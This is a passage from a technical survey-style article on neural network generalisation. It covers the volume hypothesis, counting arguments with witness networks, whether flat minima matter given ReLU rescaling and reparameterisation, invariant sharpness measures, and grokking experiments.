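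The main limitation is that the Gaussian process only approximates random networks, which were never actually sampled. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested Guess and Check directly, along with other methods that don't use gradients. Guess and Check is feasible only with very little data, because a network that answers a two-class question at random fits 10 examples about once in 1,000 draws, and 50 examples about once in 10¹⁵. Real networks do better when the correct labels follow a simple pattern, but the chance still falls quickly. With small training sets, Chiang and colleagues found that the gradient-free methods reached about the same test accuracy as SGD.

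In their title, they attribute generalisation to the loss landscape, but it may come from the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that the result still holds when squared error replaces cross-entropy as the loss, but fails for an "unbiased learner" architecture, which lacks the usual bias towards simple functions. On this account, random networks of the usual kinds compute simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training data tends to fit new data too. The volume hypothesis would then hold for the architectures people use, but not for neural networks in general.

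### The counting argument

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect random solutions to generalise. Madhow and Wang describe and extend the argument in *Deep lifts* (2026). Suppose a small network can compute the true function, and the network being trained is much larger. The large network can copy the small one with some of its neurons and switch off the rest. Many of the weights attached to the switched-off neurons can then take any value without making a difference, so one small network corresponds to a huge number of settings of the large network's weights.

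Suppose the large network has N weights with q possible values each, and fixing K of them is enough to make it compute the true function. Then at least q^(N−K) settings fit the training data, whichever examples it contains. Now consider the settings with an error rate above t. There are at most q^N of them, and each has a chance of at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−tn), of fitting n random examples. So if you pick one of the fitting settings at random, the probability that its error rate is above t is at most

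q^N × e^(−tn) / q^(N−K) = q^K × e^(−tn)

N has cancelled out, so only the K weights that matter raise the limit on the error rate. Suppose a network has 50,000 weights, each with 16 possible values, and fixing 5,000 of them is enough. With a million training examples, a random setting that fits them all will almost certainly have an error rate below about 1.4%. If all 50,000 weights had to be fixed, the limit would be about 14%.

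This resembles Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument that networks with short descriptions generalise better. Here, though, the optimiser doesn't have to search for short descriptions, because networks in which only K weights have to be right are already the most common among those that fit.

The argument fails if the weights can take any real value, because the probability of drawing K exact values is then zero. Madhow and Wang solved this by allowing the K weights to vary a little. They call the small network a witness. A lift is a setting of the large network that reproduces the witness's outputs almost exactly.

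Suppose the witness has width w (neurons per layer) and depth d (number of layers), and the large network has width W and depth D. Building a lift starts with adding layers to the witness until its depth is D. In each layer of the large network, w neurons then copy the witness, with weights very close to the witness's own. The connections from these neurons to the other W − w neurons are close to zero. The other neurons also have strongly negative biases (constants added to their inputs), so their ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, outputs zero. The connections leading out of them can then have any value in the allowed range. Only about wW of the roughly W² weights in each layer have to lie in a narrow interval, or about wWD in the whole network.

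The theorem for predicting numbers assumes that the training labels are exact values of the true function, that all weights lie between −M and M for some M of at least 1, and that the large network is wider than the witness and at least as deep. The witness must match the true function to within τ/2 on every possible input. Now draw the weights of the large network uniformly from all the settings that match every training label to within τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance that this network is wrong by more than τ on a new input is less than

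(C × wWD × log q_eff + log(1/δ)) / n

C is a constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. q_eff plays the role that q has in the discrete argument, and its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to d. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the rate is wdWD/n. The large network has about W²D weights, so when the witness is small, the bound is much tighter than one that counts every weight. The bound also applies to the smallest witness that exists, even if nobody knows what it is.

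The factor d arises because small changes to the weights can grow as they pass through the layers. If a witness is less sensitive to such changes, its weights can vary more, which gives it a larger volume of lifts and a tighter bound. So the argument still involves a kind of flatness, as a property of the small network.

For realistic amounts of data, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. For images of 784 pixels with values up to 1, a witness with w = 10 and d = 3, and a network with W = 100 and D = 5, Madhow and Wang's formula gives about 90 for log q_eff when M = 1 and τ = 0.01. The bound is then above 1 unless there are more than about 450,000 examples, even if C is only 1. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound also stays above roughly Wε, so at a width of 100 it is useless once 1% of the labels are wrong.

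The theorem is still useful as an explanation because it proves that architecture alone can favour good solutions. It doesn't directly apply to SGD, which doesn't draw solutions uniformly. Madhow and Wang acknowledge this and call their random procedure the "dumbest possible" learning rule. Evidence like that of Mingard and colleagues is needed to connect the theorem to ordinary training.

### Width and depth

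*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) disputes the results of Chiang and colleagues. According to Alexander and colleagues, Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in the earlier experiments and found in their own that Guess and Check generalised worse than gradient descent. Making the networks wider helped gradient descent but not Guess and Check. If this is right, the architecture alone doesn't explain why wide networks generalise well. Making the networks deeper hurt both methods, but Peleg and Hein are cautious about this result, which conflicts with a lot of other evidence that depth helps.

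Alexander and colleagues studied the effects of width and depth in matrix factorisation, a setting simple enough for proofs. The task is to recover a hidden matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The hidden matrix has low rank, which means a few of its rows determine the others. The model's estimate is a product of several weight matrices, sometimes with an activation function between them. In the width experiments, the hidden matrix had 25 entries and rank one, and there were 15 measurements. Infinitely many matrices fit those measurements, but few of them have rank one.

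Their first theorem shows that if the activation function is antisymmetric (as with tanh, or no activation at all), then as the width grows, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing one random setting of the weights and ignoring the data. In a very wide model, the entries of the product behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measurements gives no information about anything they leave out. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent, with two layers, no activation, small starting weights and suitable measurements, recovers the hidden matrix with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Together, these theorems are the first proof that gradient descent can generalise where Guess and Check cannot.

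Their second theorem, on depth, supports the volume hypothesis. If there is no activation function and the hidden matrix has rank one, the probability that Guess and Check fails to generalise falls in proportion to 1/depth. The product of many random matrices is usually close to a rank-one matrix, so deep models are already biased towards solutions of the right rank. The experiments showed both effects, including with an activation function that the theorems don't cover.

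The apparent contradiction between the first theorem and Mingard and colleagues' result comes from a difference in the data. Their Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide networks, gets only 1.61% of the digits wrong. Two pictures of the digit 4 have a lot in common, so a random network tends to treat them alike, and one that fits the first is more likely to get the second right. In matrix factorisation, each column of the matrix is like the network's output for an input that has nothing in common with the others, and the test covers only what the measurements leave out. The theorem therefore shows that the volume hypothesis can fail, but isn't strong evidence that the hypothesis fails on images. The theorem is also compatible with Madhow and Wang's bound, which gets worse as W grows.

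Another gap is that the theorems use differently scaled distributions of random weights. The theorem about width also fixes in advance how closely a guess must fit the training data, so it doesn't show whether Guess and Check would generalise well if the fit had to be much closer.

### Minima learned from more data

Fan and colleagues found that networks trained on more data ended in smaller basins. If large basins generalise best, these networks should have ended in larger ones. The researchers trained some networks on a small part of a dataset and others on much more of it, then measured each network's basin volume using the training loss on the small part alone. With MNIST, for example, they compared networks trained on 60 images with networks trained on all 60,000. Both kinds fit the 60 images, so both are minima of the same loss.

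The networks trained on 60,000 images had much smaller basins on that loss than those trained on 60, even though their test accuracy was higher (97.7% versus 67.5%). The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a dataset of clothing images. As the training set grew, almost all basins shrank, but the ones that training had previously found shrank fastest, leaving the basins of better solutions as the largest.

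Training tended to find the largest basins, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but contrary to the usual account, these did not generalise best. If the solutions that training finds are typical, then with 60 training images, most of the low-loss region consists of models that misclassify about a third of the digits. Whether most minima generalise well therefore depends on the amount of training data, and the volume hypothesis can also explain why training on few examples doesn't give better results.

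The experiments also partly address the doubt about poisoning. Extra data shrinks basins even when it is correctly labelled, so a small basin does not by itself show that a solution is bad. However, Fan and colleagues found that wrongly labelled data shrinks basins more than the same amount of correctly labelled data. So part of the difference that Huang and colleagues measured seems to be due to bad generalisation.

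There were exceptions on a problem with two interleaved spirals and on arithmetic modulo 97, where training on larger datasets sometimes ended in a smaller basin than training on even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many similar small basins could add up to a large total volume. This is possible, but their method can't check it because it measures only one basin at a time. Their suggestion also makes the hypothesis hard to refute with this kind of measurement, because a small basin needn't count against it even though a large one counts in its favour.

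The arithmetic task is a second counterexample to the idea that larger basins generalise better, and here the training data stayed the same. The network quickly fitted the third of the problems it was trained on, but did badly on the rest for a long time before suddenly improving, a pattern known as grokking. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply, while the basin volume fell steadily. But when Fan and colleagues varied only the batch size on MNIST, larger basins went with better test accuracy.

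### From small tasks to large models

The direct evidence for the volume hypothesis comes from tasks far smaller than those people now use neural networks for. Chiang and colleagues' comparison relied on very small training sets, and Mingard and colleagues distinguished functions only by their two-class predictions on 50 or 100 test examples. Volume estimates work on larger networks, but they are least reliable in high dimensions. Faster computers won't make Guess and Check possible on a dataset like ImageNet, because the chance that a random network fits the data falls roughly exponentially with the number of examples. Theorems about solutions that fit every example also don't describe language models well, because developers don't train these models until they predict every word of the training text correctly.

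Random guessing does work on large language models that have already been trained. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random changes to all the weights of models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. The larger the model, the greater the share of changes that improved its score on tasks such as mathematics problems. They turned this into a training method, which tries thousands of random changes, keeps the 50 that score best on some training examples and takes a majority vote of their answers. On models with up to 8 billion weights, it mostly matched or beat standard methods for further training with the same amount of computation. (Some of those methods answered only once per question, which put them at a disadvantage, and part of the improvement came from better formatting of the answers.)

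Gan and Isola conclude that once a model is well trained, it doesn't matter much which method adapts it to a new task. This resembles the volume hypothesis but doesn't test it. They made random changes to weights that gradient-based training had already found, and guessing weights from scratch would be hopeless. They also looked for higher scores, not for weights that fit a training set. The solutions they found weren't interchangeable either, because the changes that most improved one task often made the model worse at others.

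## The case that flat and sharp minima are an artefact of parameterisation

Flatness and basin volume describe the region of weight space around a solution, but test error depends only on the predictions the network makes. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, argued that this mismatch undermines the usual claim that flat minima generalise better. Their argument has three premises:

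1. If two settings of the weights give the same prediction for every input, they have the same test error.
2. In many common networks, every solution belongs to an infinite family of settings that give the same predictions.
3. Within such a family, the usual measures of flatness either vary without limit or are infinite everywhere.

So for any minimum that generalises well, there is another that generalises exactly as well and is as sharp as you like. The first premise is true by definition, and the other two follow from a simple property of the ReLU activation.

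### Rescaling a ReLU network

Because ReLU only replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying its input by a positive number α also multiplies its output by α. So you can multiply all the weights leading into a layer, and any biases in that layer, by α, divide all the weights leading out of it by α, and get the same predictions. This also works for convolutional layers and for networks with no activation function.

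The smallest example is a network with one hidden neuron and two positive weights, so for a positive input x the output is w₁w₂x. If the only training input is 1, with target 1, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every point (a, 1/a) is a minimum with zero loss, and the network computes the same function at all of them. The Hessian at (a, 1/a) has rows (1/a², 1) and (1, a²), so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + 1/a².

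| Weights | Training loss | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Highest loss within a distance of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0.011 |
| (3, ⅓) | 0 | 9.11 | 0.046 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0 | 100.01 | 0.50 |

By the Hessian, the last minimum is 50 times as sharp as the first, although no possible test could tell the two networks apart.

Dinh and colleagues worked out how rescaling affects three definitions of flatness. One is the volume of the largest connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within ε of its value at the minimum, which is how they read Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero. To prove this, they take a small box around the minimum in which the loss stays low. Rescaling by α turns it into another low-loss box. If the two layers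 have different numbers of weights, a suitable α makes the box's volume as large as you like. If they have the same number, the volume doesn't change, but repeated rescaling gives infinitely many boxes that don't overlap, so their total volume is infinite.

In the example, the loss is below 0.005 wherever w₁w₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1. This band gets thinner as w₁ grows, but its area is about 0.46 between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10, and each further tenfold increase in w₁ adds the same amount, so the total area is infinite. Measured by volume, all minima are then equally flat, and volume can't be used to tell which ones generalise well.

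Rescaling can give the Hessian almost any size. Multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α divides the second derivatives within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second by α². A suitable α therefore makes the largest eigenvalue and the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) arbitrarily large.

In deeper networks, rescaling can make many directions steep at once. Ignoring a few steep directions therefore doesn't avoid the problem, even though Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their large-batch solutions rose steeply in only about 5% of the space. Dinh and colleagues show that if the Hessian has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, then shrinking every other layer and enlarging the smallest to compensate can make at least r − m of the eigenvalues arbitrarily large.

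Their third definition, a simplified form of the measure Keskar and colleagues used, is the largest rise in the loss within a distance ε of the minimum, divided by one plus the loss at the minimum. If you shrink one layer until its weights have norm ε, the ball of radius ε around the minimum includes a point where that layer is zero. At that point the network gives the same output for every input, so the loss is at least as high as that of the best constant prediction. The last row of the table reaches 0.50 because moving from (10, 0.1) to (10, 0) makes the output zero.

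The original measure searches a box that gives large weights more room to move, but this only partly corrects for rescaling. With ε = 0.001, the sharpness in the example is about 0.0008 at (1, 1) and about 50 at (1000, 0.001). Keskar and colleagues also used a version that searches only a random subspace, and Dinh and colleagues could not show that rescaling causes a similar problem for that version.

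The rescaling argument shows that a good solution can be arbitrarily sharp, but not that a bad one can be arbitrarily flat. In the example, a² + 1/a² is never less than 2. A defender of flatness could therefore define a function's sharpness as the lowest sharpness of any weights that compute it. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) identifies (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as the flattest minima even when the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)⁴, whose Hessian is zero at every minimum.

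But the lowest possible sharpness depends on the architecture. In *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020) studied networks with one weight per layer and found that the sharpness of the flattest minimum grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. With a target of 1 and half the squared error as the loss, it equals the number of layers, so writing the same function with ten weights instead of two raises its lowest possible sharpness from 2 to 10.

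### Changing the coordinates of weight space

Besides rescaling, which moves to a different point in weight space, Dinh and colleagues considered describing the same network with different numbers. Suppose a weight w is always positive and you write it as eᵘ, so that training adjusts u instead of w. People often do this for variances, which can't be negative. At a minimum, the curvature with respect to u is w² times the curvature with respect to w. Two minima at w = 0.1 and w = 10 that both have a curvature of 1 with respect to w therefore have curvatures of 0.01 and 100 with respect to u.

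If the weights w are written as a function g(u) of new coordinates u, the Hessian H at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ, where J is the matrix of first derivatives of g. Dinh and colleagues construct functions g that change the relative flatness of any finite set of minima. So in some coordinates, the minima that generalise well are the sharp ones.

The argument applies to coordinates used in practice, not only to contrived ones. Weight normalisation, a common technique, writes a neuron's weights as a length s times the direction of another vector v. Only the direction of v matters, so multiplying v by 10 leaves the network unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to v by 100. Every minimum, good or bad, can therefore be made as flat or as sharp in v as you like. This closes the gap that the rescaling argument left open, at least for networks trained this way.

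Changing coordinates does not invalidate the PAC-Bayes bounds. It changes the widths of both the prior P and the distribution Q around the trained weights, but the divergence between them, which sets the penalty, stays the same. The penalty is lower when Q is wide relative to P, so the width of Q alone is a poor guide to the penalty.

Dinh and colleagues warn that measuring how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the input, instead of the weights, gives a result that depends on the input's coordinates. For example, dividing all pixel values by 255 makes the slope of the prediction 255 times as steep.

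### Weakness as an alternative to flatness

Bennett (2026), in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same mathematics. Rescaling can increase the Hessian by two orders of magnitude without changing any prediction, and Bennett argues that sharpness that is so easy to produce can't cause anything. Dinh and colleagues concluded only that claims about flatness need a more careful definition and a specified set of coordinates.

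Bennett proposes that the real cause of good generalisation is "weakness", defined as the volume of completions compatible with the learned function. Roughly, a function is weak if it is compatible with many ways of settling unseen cases. Weakness depends on what the network does, not on its weights, so reparameterisation can't change it. The definition still depends on a choice of representation, because it requires a language for describing the completions. Bennett proves that preferring weak functions is the best strategy in the worst case if the demands on the learner are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

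In the main experiment, Bennett compared 100 networks with identical architecture and training on MNIST. The correlation with generalisation was 0.374 for weakness and −0.226 for sharpness, while simplicity did not predict generalisation. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the correlation for weakness was 0.384, and simplicity had some predictive value.

These results favour weakness over sharpness, but they don't show that flat minima are an illusion. The negative correlation means that sharper networks generalised worse, as the theory of flat minima predicts. Neither correlation is strong. The squared correlations are about 14% for weakness and 5% for sharpness, so each measure leaves most of the variation unexplained.

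Bennett also reports that an advantage for large batches on MNIST fell from 1.6% with 2,000 training images to 0.02% with 60,000. (Keskar and colleagues found an advantage for small batches, so the direction of Bennett's result is unusual.) Bennett argues that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data is a confounder, not a cause. This doesn't follow, because networks trained on all 60,000 images make so few errors that no cause could make much difference.

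### Measures that rescaling does not change

Many researchers accept the objection and change the measure of flatness. Multiplying a weight by 10 divides the curvature in its direction by 100, so the curvature times the square of the weight stays the same. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applies this idea to each neuron, using wᵀHw, where w is the vector of the neuron's incoming weights and H is the Hessian for those weights. For the first weight in the example, this is a² × 1/a² = 1, whatever the value of a.

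Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, extended the idea to a whole layer:

relative flatness = Σₛ Σₜ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ × Tr(Hₛₜ)

Here wₛ is the row of weights leading into neuron s, ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ is the scalar product of two rows, Hₛₜ contains the second derivatives with respect to one weight from row s and one from row t, and Tr is the trace. A low value means a flat minimum, despite the name.

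This measure does not change when one layer's weights are multiplied by a factor and another's are divided by it. Rescaling individual neurons does not change it either, unless those neurons supply the inputs to the layer being measured, in which case it can change. For example, suppose one output adds up two inputs of 1, each with a weight of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The relative flatness is 2 × 2 = 4. If the first input becomes 10 and its weight becomes 0.1, the output is the same, but the relative flatness is 1.01 × 101 ≈ 102. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by first rescaling each input according to how much it varies across the training examples.

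Relative flatness can differ between solutions that have the same Hessian. In the linear model w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the Hessian is the same at (1, 2) and (5, 0), but relative flatness is 25 at (1, 2) and 125 at (5, 0). In a linear model trained on squared error, relative flatness is a constant times the squared norm of the weights, which is also the penalty used in weight decay. So relative flatness partly measures the size of the weights.

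The theory behind relative flatness also depends on assumptions about the data. Petzka and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between training and test loss that holds only if the training examples are representative and small changes to a network's internal features don't change the correct label. When they generated artificial data that broke the assumption about labels, relative flatness no longer correlated with generalisation.

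Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, introduced, keeps the search for the worst nearby loss but changes what counts as nearby:

adaptive sharpness = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ / |w|‖ ≤ ρ

Each weight's change is divided by the size of that weight, so a weight of 10 can move 100 times as far as a weight of 0.1. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) show that, for a small ρ and the ordinary Euclidean norm, this sharpness at a minimum is approximately ρ²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries |wᵢ|Hᵢⱼ|wⱼ|. In the two-weight example, all four entries are 1 at every minimum, so the largest eigenvalue is always 2.

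Adaptive sharpness doesn't change when individual weights are multiplied in ways that preserve the network's predictions. Examples are the rescalings that normalisation layers make possible, and multiplying a transformer's query weights while dividing its key weights by the same number. But attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so applying the same rotation to both also leaves the scores unchanged. Suppose a model's only output is a score, the scalar product of two query weights with two key weights. If both pairs are (1, 0), the score is 1. Rotating both by 45° turns each into about (0.71, 0.71), and the score is still 1. With a target of 1 and half the squared error as the loss, the largest Hessian eigenvalue stays at 2, but the eigenvalue for adaptive sharpness falls from 2 to 1. So correcting for scale makes the measure depend on rotation, even though the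 largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian doesn't. *Hide & Seek* (2025) addresses such symmetries with a geometry that treats all equivalent settings of the weights as a single point.

Sharpness also depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles the scores for all classes, so the network still chooses the same class and its error rate doesn't change. But once a network has fitted its training data, larger scores push cross-entropy towards zero, and adaptive sharpness falls with it. (This isn't strictly a reparameterisation, because the network becomes more confident.) Andriushchenko and colleagues correct for scale by dividing the scores by their standard deviation across the classes.

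A measure that is unaffected by rescaling can still be a poor predictor of generalisation. Petzka and colleagues tested another such measure, the Fisher–Rao norm, and it had the weakest correlation with generalisation of all the measures they compared.

### Fisher-based sharpness

The measures above correct for particular symmetries. A more ambitious approach is to find one that survives any smooth change of coordinates. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, use

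Fisher-based sharpness = Tr(G⁻¹H)

G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when its weights change. Its entry for weights i and j is the average product of the slopes of the log probability with respect to those two weights. A change of coordinates transforms G and H in the same way, so the effects of the change cancel in the trace.

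However, *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) shows that the cancellation doesn't depend on using Fisher information. Any positive-definite matrix works as G if you transform it along with the coordinates. You could choose the identity matrix in the original coordinates, which gives ordinary sharpness as measured in those coordinates. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) would then still have very different sharpness, because they are different points, not two descriptions of one point. Invariance to coordinates therefore doesn't determine which measure is right.

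Fisher information has its own difficulty, because G usually has no inverse in a network with more weights than it needs. In the two-weight example, if you treat the squared error as coming from normally distributed labels with a variance of 1, G and H are the same matrix, and one of its eigenvalues is zero. If you ignore that direction, the trace is 1 at every minimum. Whenever a model fits all its examples exactly under squared error, the exact measure likewise only counts the directions in which the predictions can change, so it doesn't measure how steep the loss is.

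In practice, Ahmed and colleagues estimated only the diagonal of each matrix and added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.01. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Data | Batch size | Fisher-based sharpness | Hessian trace | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
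| MNIST | 32 | 388 | 0.8 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 128 | 12,285 | 24.6 | 98.1% |
| MNIST | 512 | 71,656 | 143.7 | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 128,412 | 299.0 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 386,247 | 825.7 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 802,797 | 1,658.8 | 76.6% |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that their measure tracks generalisation in ways that ordinary sharpness does not, but their results don't support this. On MNIST, the Fisher-based sharpness is about 500 times the Hessian trace at every batch size, so it adds almost no information. On CIFAR-10, the flattest solutions by either measure don't have the best test accuracy. When they varied the learning rate instead, the highest rate gave the lowest Fisher-based sharpness and by far the worst accuracy, 60.9%. They attribute this to training that failed to converge, which is plausible, but that explanation means low sharpness is informative only if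 you already know that training converged.

The two measures clearly disagree in one comparison. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, Adam's solutions were flatter than SGD's by the Fisher-based measure (226,738 against 386,247) but sharper by the ordinary measure, the Hessian trace (1,158 against 826). SGD had slightly better test accuracy (80.3% against 79.4%), so the Hessian trace ranked the two optimisers correctly here.

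The diagonal estimate also loses the exact invariance that was the reason for using Fisher information. When Ahmed and colleagues rescaled the layers of a network, the estimate changed much less than the Hessian trace did, but it still changed. Their PAC-Bayes bound is meant to show that flatter minima generalise better, but sharpness is in the denominator, so the bound gets tighter as sharpness rises. They also argue that SGD favours minima with low Fisher-based sharpness, but concede that in their approximation the probability of ending in a basin depends only on the Hessian.

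### Whether training reaches the rescaled points

A simpler reply to Dinh and colleagues is that people don't multiply one layer of a trained network by 100 in practice, so flatness could still be informative about the minima that training reaches.

The two-weight example supports this. If gradient descent takes very small steps, w₁² − w₂² stays constant during training. Starting from (0.5, 0.4), the weights end near (1.02, 0.98), where the largest eigenvalue is 2.002. To end at (10, 0.1), they would have to start with w₁ at about 10 or more, and standard methods for choosing starting weights avoid such imbalances. Larger steps make sharp minima even harder to reach because they overshoot. Mulayoff and Michaeli show gradient descent starting close to a sharp minimum and moving along the valley until it reaches a flatter part. Keskar and colleagues didn't rescale their networks, so the large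 differences in sharpness they measured came from training.

But ordinary training can change the scale of the weights without changing the function. Many networks use batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's outputs, so multiplying the weights just before it by 10 doesn't change the predictions but divides the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights by 100. Weight decay pulls these weights towards zero, which makes the minimum sharper by the usual measures even if the function stays the same. This makes sharpness a particularly unreliable way to compare networks trained with different amounts of weight decay. When Kwon and colleagues varied weight decay, ordinary sharpness tended to be lower in networks that generalised worse (a rank correlation of −0.297), while adaptive sharpness tended to be higher (0.534).

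The reply therefore works best for networks with the same architecture and similar training. Even for these networks, it supports only the claim that flatness is a sign of good generalisation, not that flatness causes it. If rescaling removes the flatness without changing the test error, the cause of the low error must be a property of the function the network computes.

The argument from parameterisation is also irrelevant to whether solutions differ on new data. Liu and colleagues reached a good and a bad solution with the same network, and no rescaling or change of coordinates would bring the two solutions' test errors closer together. Nor does the argument undermine the volume hypothesis if Guess and Check defines the volume, because a change of coordinates also transforms the distribution of random weights, so the probability of each outcome stays the same.

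The choice of parameterisation can, however, affect which solution training reaches. If you write a weight w as eᵘ and take a small gradient step in u, the weight moves w² times as far as it would in a step in w with the same learning rate. A weight of 10 moves 100 times as far, and a weight of 0.1 only a hundredth as far. Each function has the same test error under both parameterisations, but gradient descent may end at a different function.

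## Whether models with equal training loss differ on new data

Liu and colleagues found two solutions on CIFAR-10 that fit the same training images, but one generalises well and the other badly. How much this matters depends on how they reached the bad solution and whether ordinary training ever produces comparable differences.

### Starting from random labels

To reach the bad solution, Liu and colleagues made copies of each training image, set a random subset of the pixels in each copy to zero and gave every copy a random label. They trained a ResNet18 network until it fitted these labels, then trained it from the resulting weights on the original images with their true labels. Producing these starting weights requires only the images, not the true labels.

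With plain SGD, the network fitted every training image from either starting point, but its test accuracy was 84.8% when it started from ordinary random weights and 56.0% when it started from weights that had fitted random labels. The gap also appeared with three other architectures and three other datasets, and was largest on CIFAR-100, at about 40 percentage points.

This may be because SGD moved the weights less from the bad starting point, by 21% of their final norm, compared with 95% from random weights. It seems to have changed the network just enough to fit the true labels, leaving most of what the network had memorised in place.

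Liu and colleagues then combined plain SGD with the usual additions, separately and together. Every run in the table fitted at least 99.99% of the training images.

| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy after fitting random labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
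| Weight decay and data augmentation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Data augmentation and weight decay are forms of explicit regularisation that work by changing the quantity SGD minimises. A network that has memorised individual images tends to misclassify flipped or shifted copies of them. Adding such copies to the training set therefore raises the network's loss, and SGD moves the weights elsewhere. Weight decay penalises large weights, and the bad solutions tended to have larger weights. In both cases the bad solution is no longer a minimum of the quantity being minimised. Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisation affects training long before the network fits the data, and also affects which of the fitting networks training reaches.

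Momentum doesn't fit this explanation, because it adds nothing to the loss yet almost closed the gap on its own. At the setting Liu and colleagues used, 0.9, momentum makes steps in a consistent direction about ten times as long, so longer steps may be enough to leave the bad region. They acknowledge that an unusually large learning rate might also do this. Their experiment therefore shows that plain SGD with an ordinary learning rate can stay near a bad starting point, but not that explicit regularisation is necessary to leave it.

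They also matched the networks on training accuracy, not training loss. Two networks that classify every training image correctly can still have different cross-entropy losses, though such a difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points.

### Grokking

A single training run can pass through a bad solution and end at a good one without sabotage. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to fill in tables of arithmetic operations, such as division modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn how the numbers were related from the examples. They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible equations.

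Training accuracy was close to 100% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half of the table barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to approach 100%. For most of the run, the network fitted its training data but was nearly useless on new equations, and by the end it got almost all of them right while fitting the same training data.

This run used Adam without weight decay, so grokking doesn't depend on explicit regularisation. But when the task was to combine permutations of five objects, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed to generalise, compared with most of the other changes that Power and colleagues tried. On the same task, with about 25–30% of the table as training data, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Networks trained on the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 memorised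 the training equations but failed on the rest, even with 95% of the table as training data.

The objection about accuracy and loss also applies here, since training loss can keep falling after training accuracy reaches 100%. But in the grokking run that Fan and colleagues measured, training loss barely changed while test accuracy rose sharply, which partly answers the objection.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay in grokking by the size of the weights. The training loss, plotted against the norm of the weights, is typically L-shaped and stays low beyond a certain norm, while the test loss is U-shaped and rises again when the weights are large. A network with large weights can therefore fit the training data and still do badly on new data until its weights shrink. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it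 on arithmetic.

A network's size also affects whether it memorises first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between memorising and generalising. They trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division and measured how long each size took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen equations, and how long it took to fit the same number of equations with random answers, which a network can only memorise.

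Memorising got much faster as the networks grew. Song and Ye estimated that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per weight. If f is the information in the random answers as a fraction of this capacity, the time to memorise them was approximately

12.07 × e^(11.1f) epochs

Memorising took about 3,100 epochs when the answers would fill half of the network's capacity and about 21 when they would fill a twentieth. The time to generalise fell less as networks grew. Small networks therefore generalised without delay, including some that had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. Larger ones memorised first and generalised later, which is called grokking. The size at which the two times were equal correlated with the size at which grokking began, though the two sizes consistently differed somewhat.

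Song and Ye's formulas also predicted that for primes above about 168, which give larger tables, no network size would grok consistently. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. So a network can have the capacity to memorise its training data without training stopping at a memorising solution.

Arithmetic tables are unusual because one rule determines every answer, and a network has either learned that rule or it hasn't. Models trained on ordinary text may also change from memorising to generalising, though less abruptly. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that this change happens at different times for different groups of training data.

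### Repeating an ordinary training run

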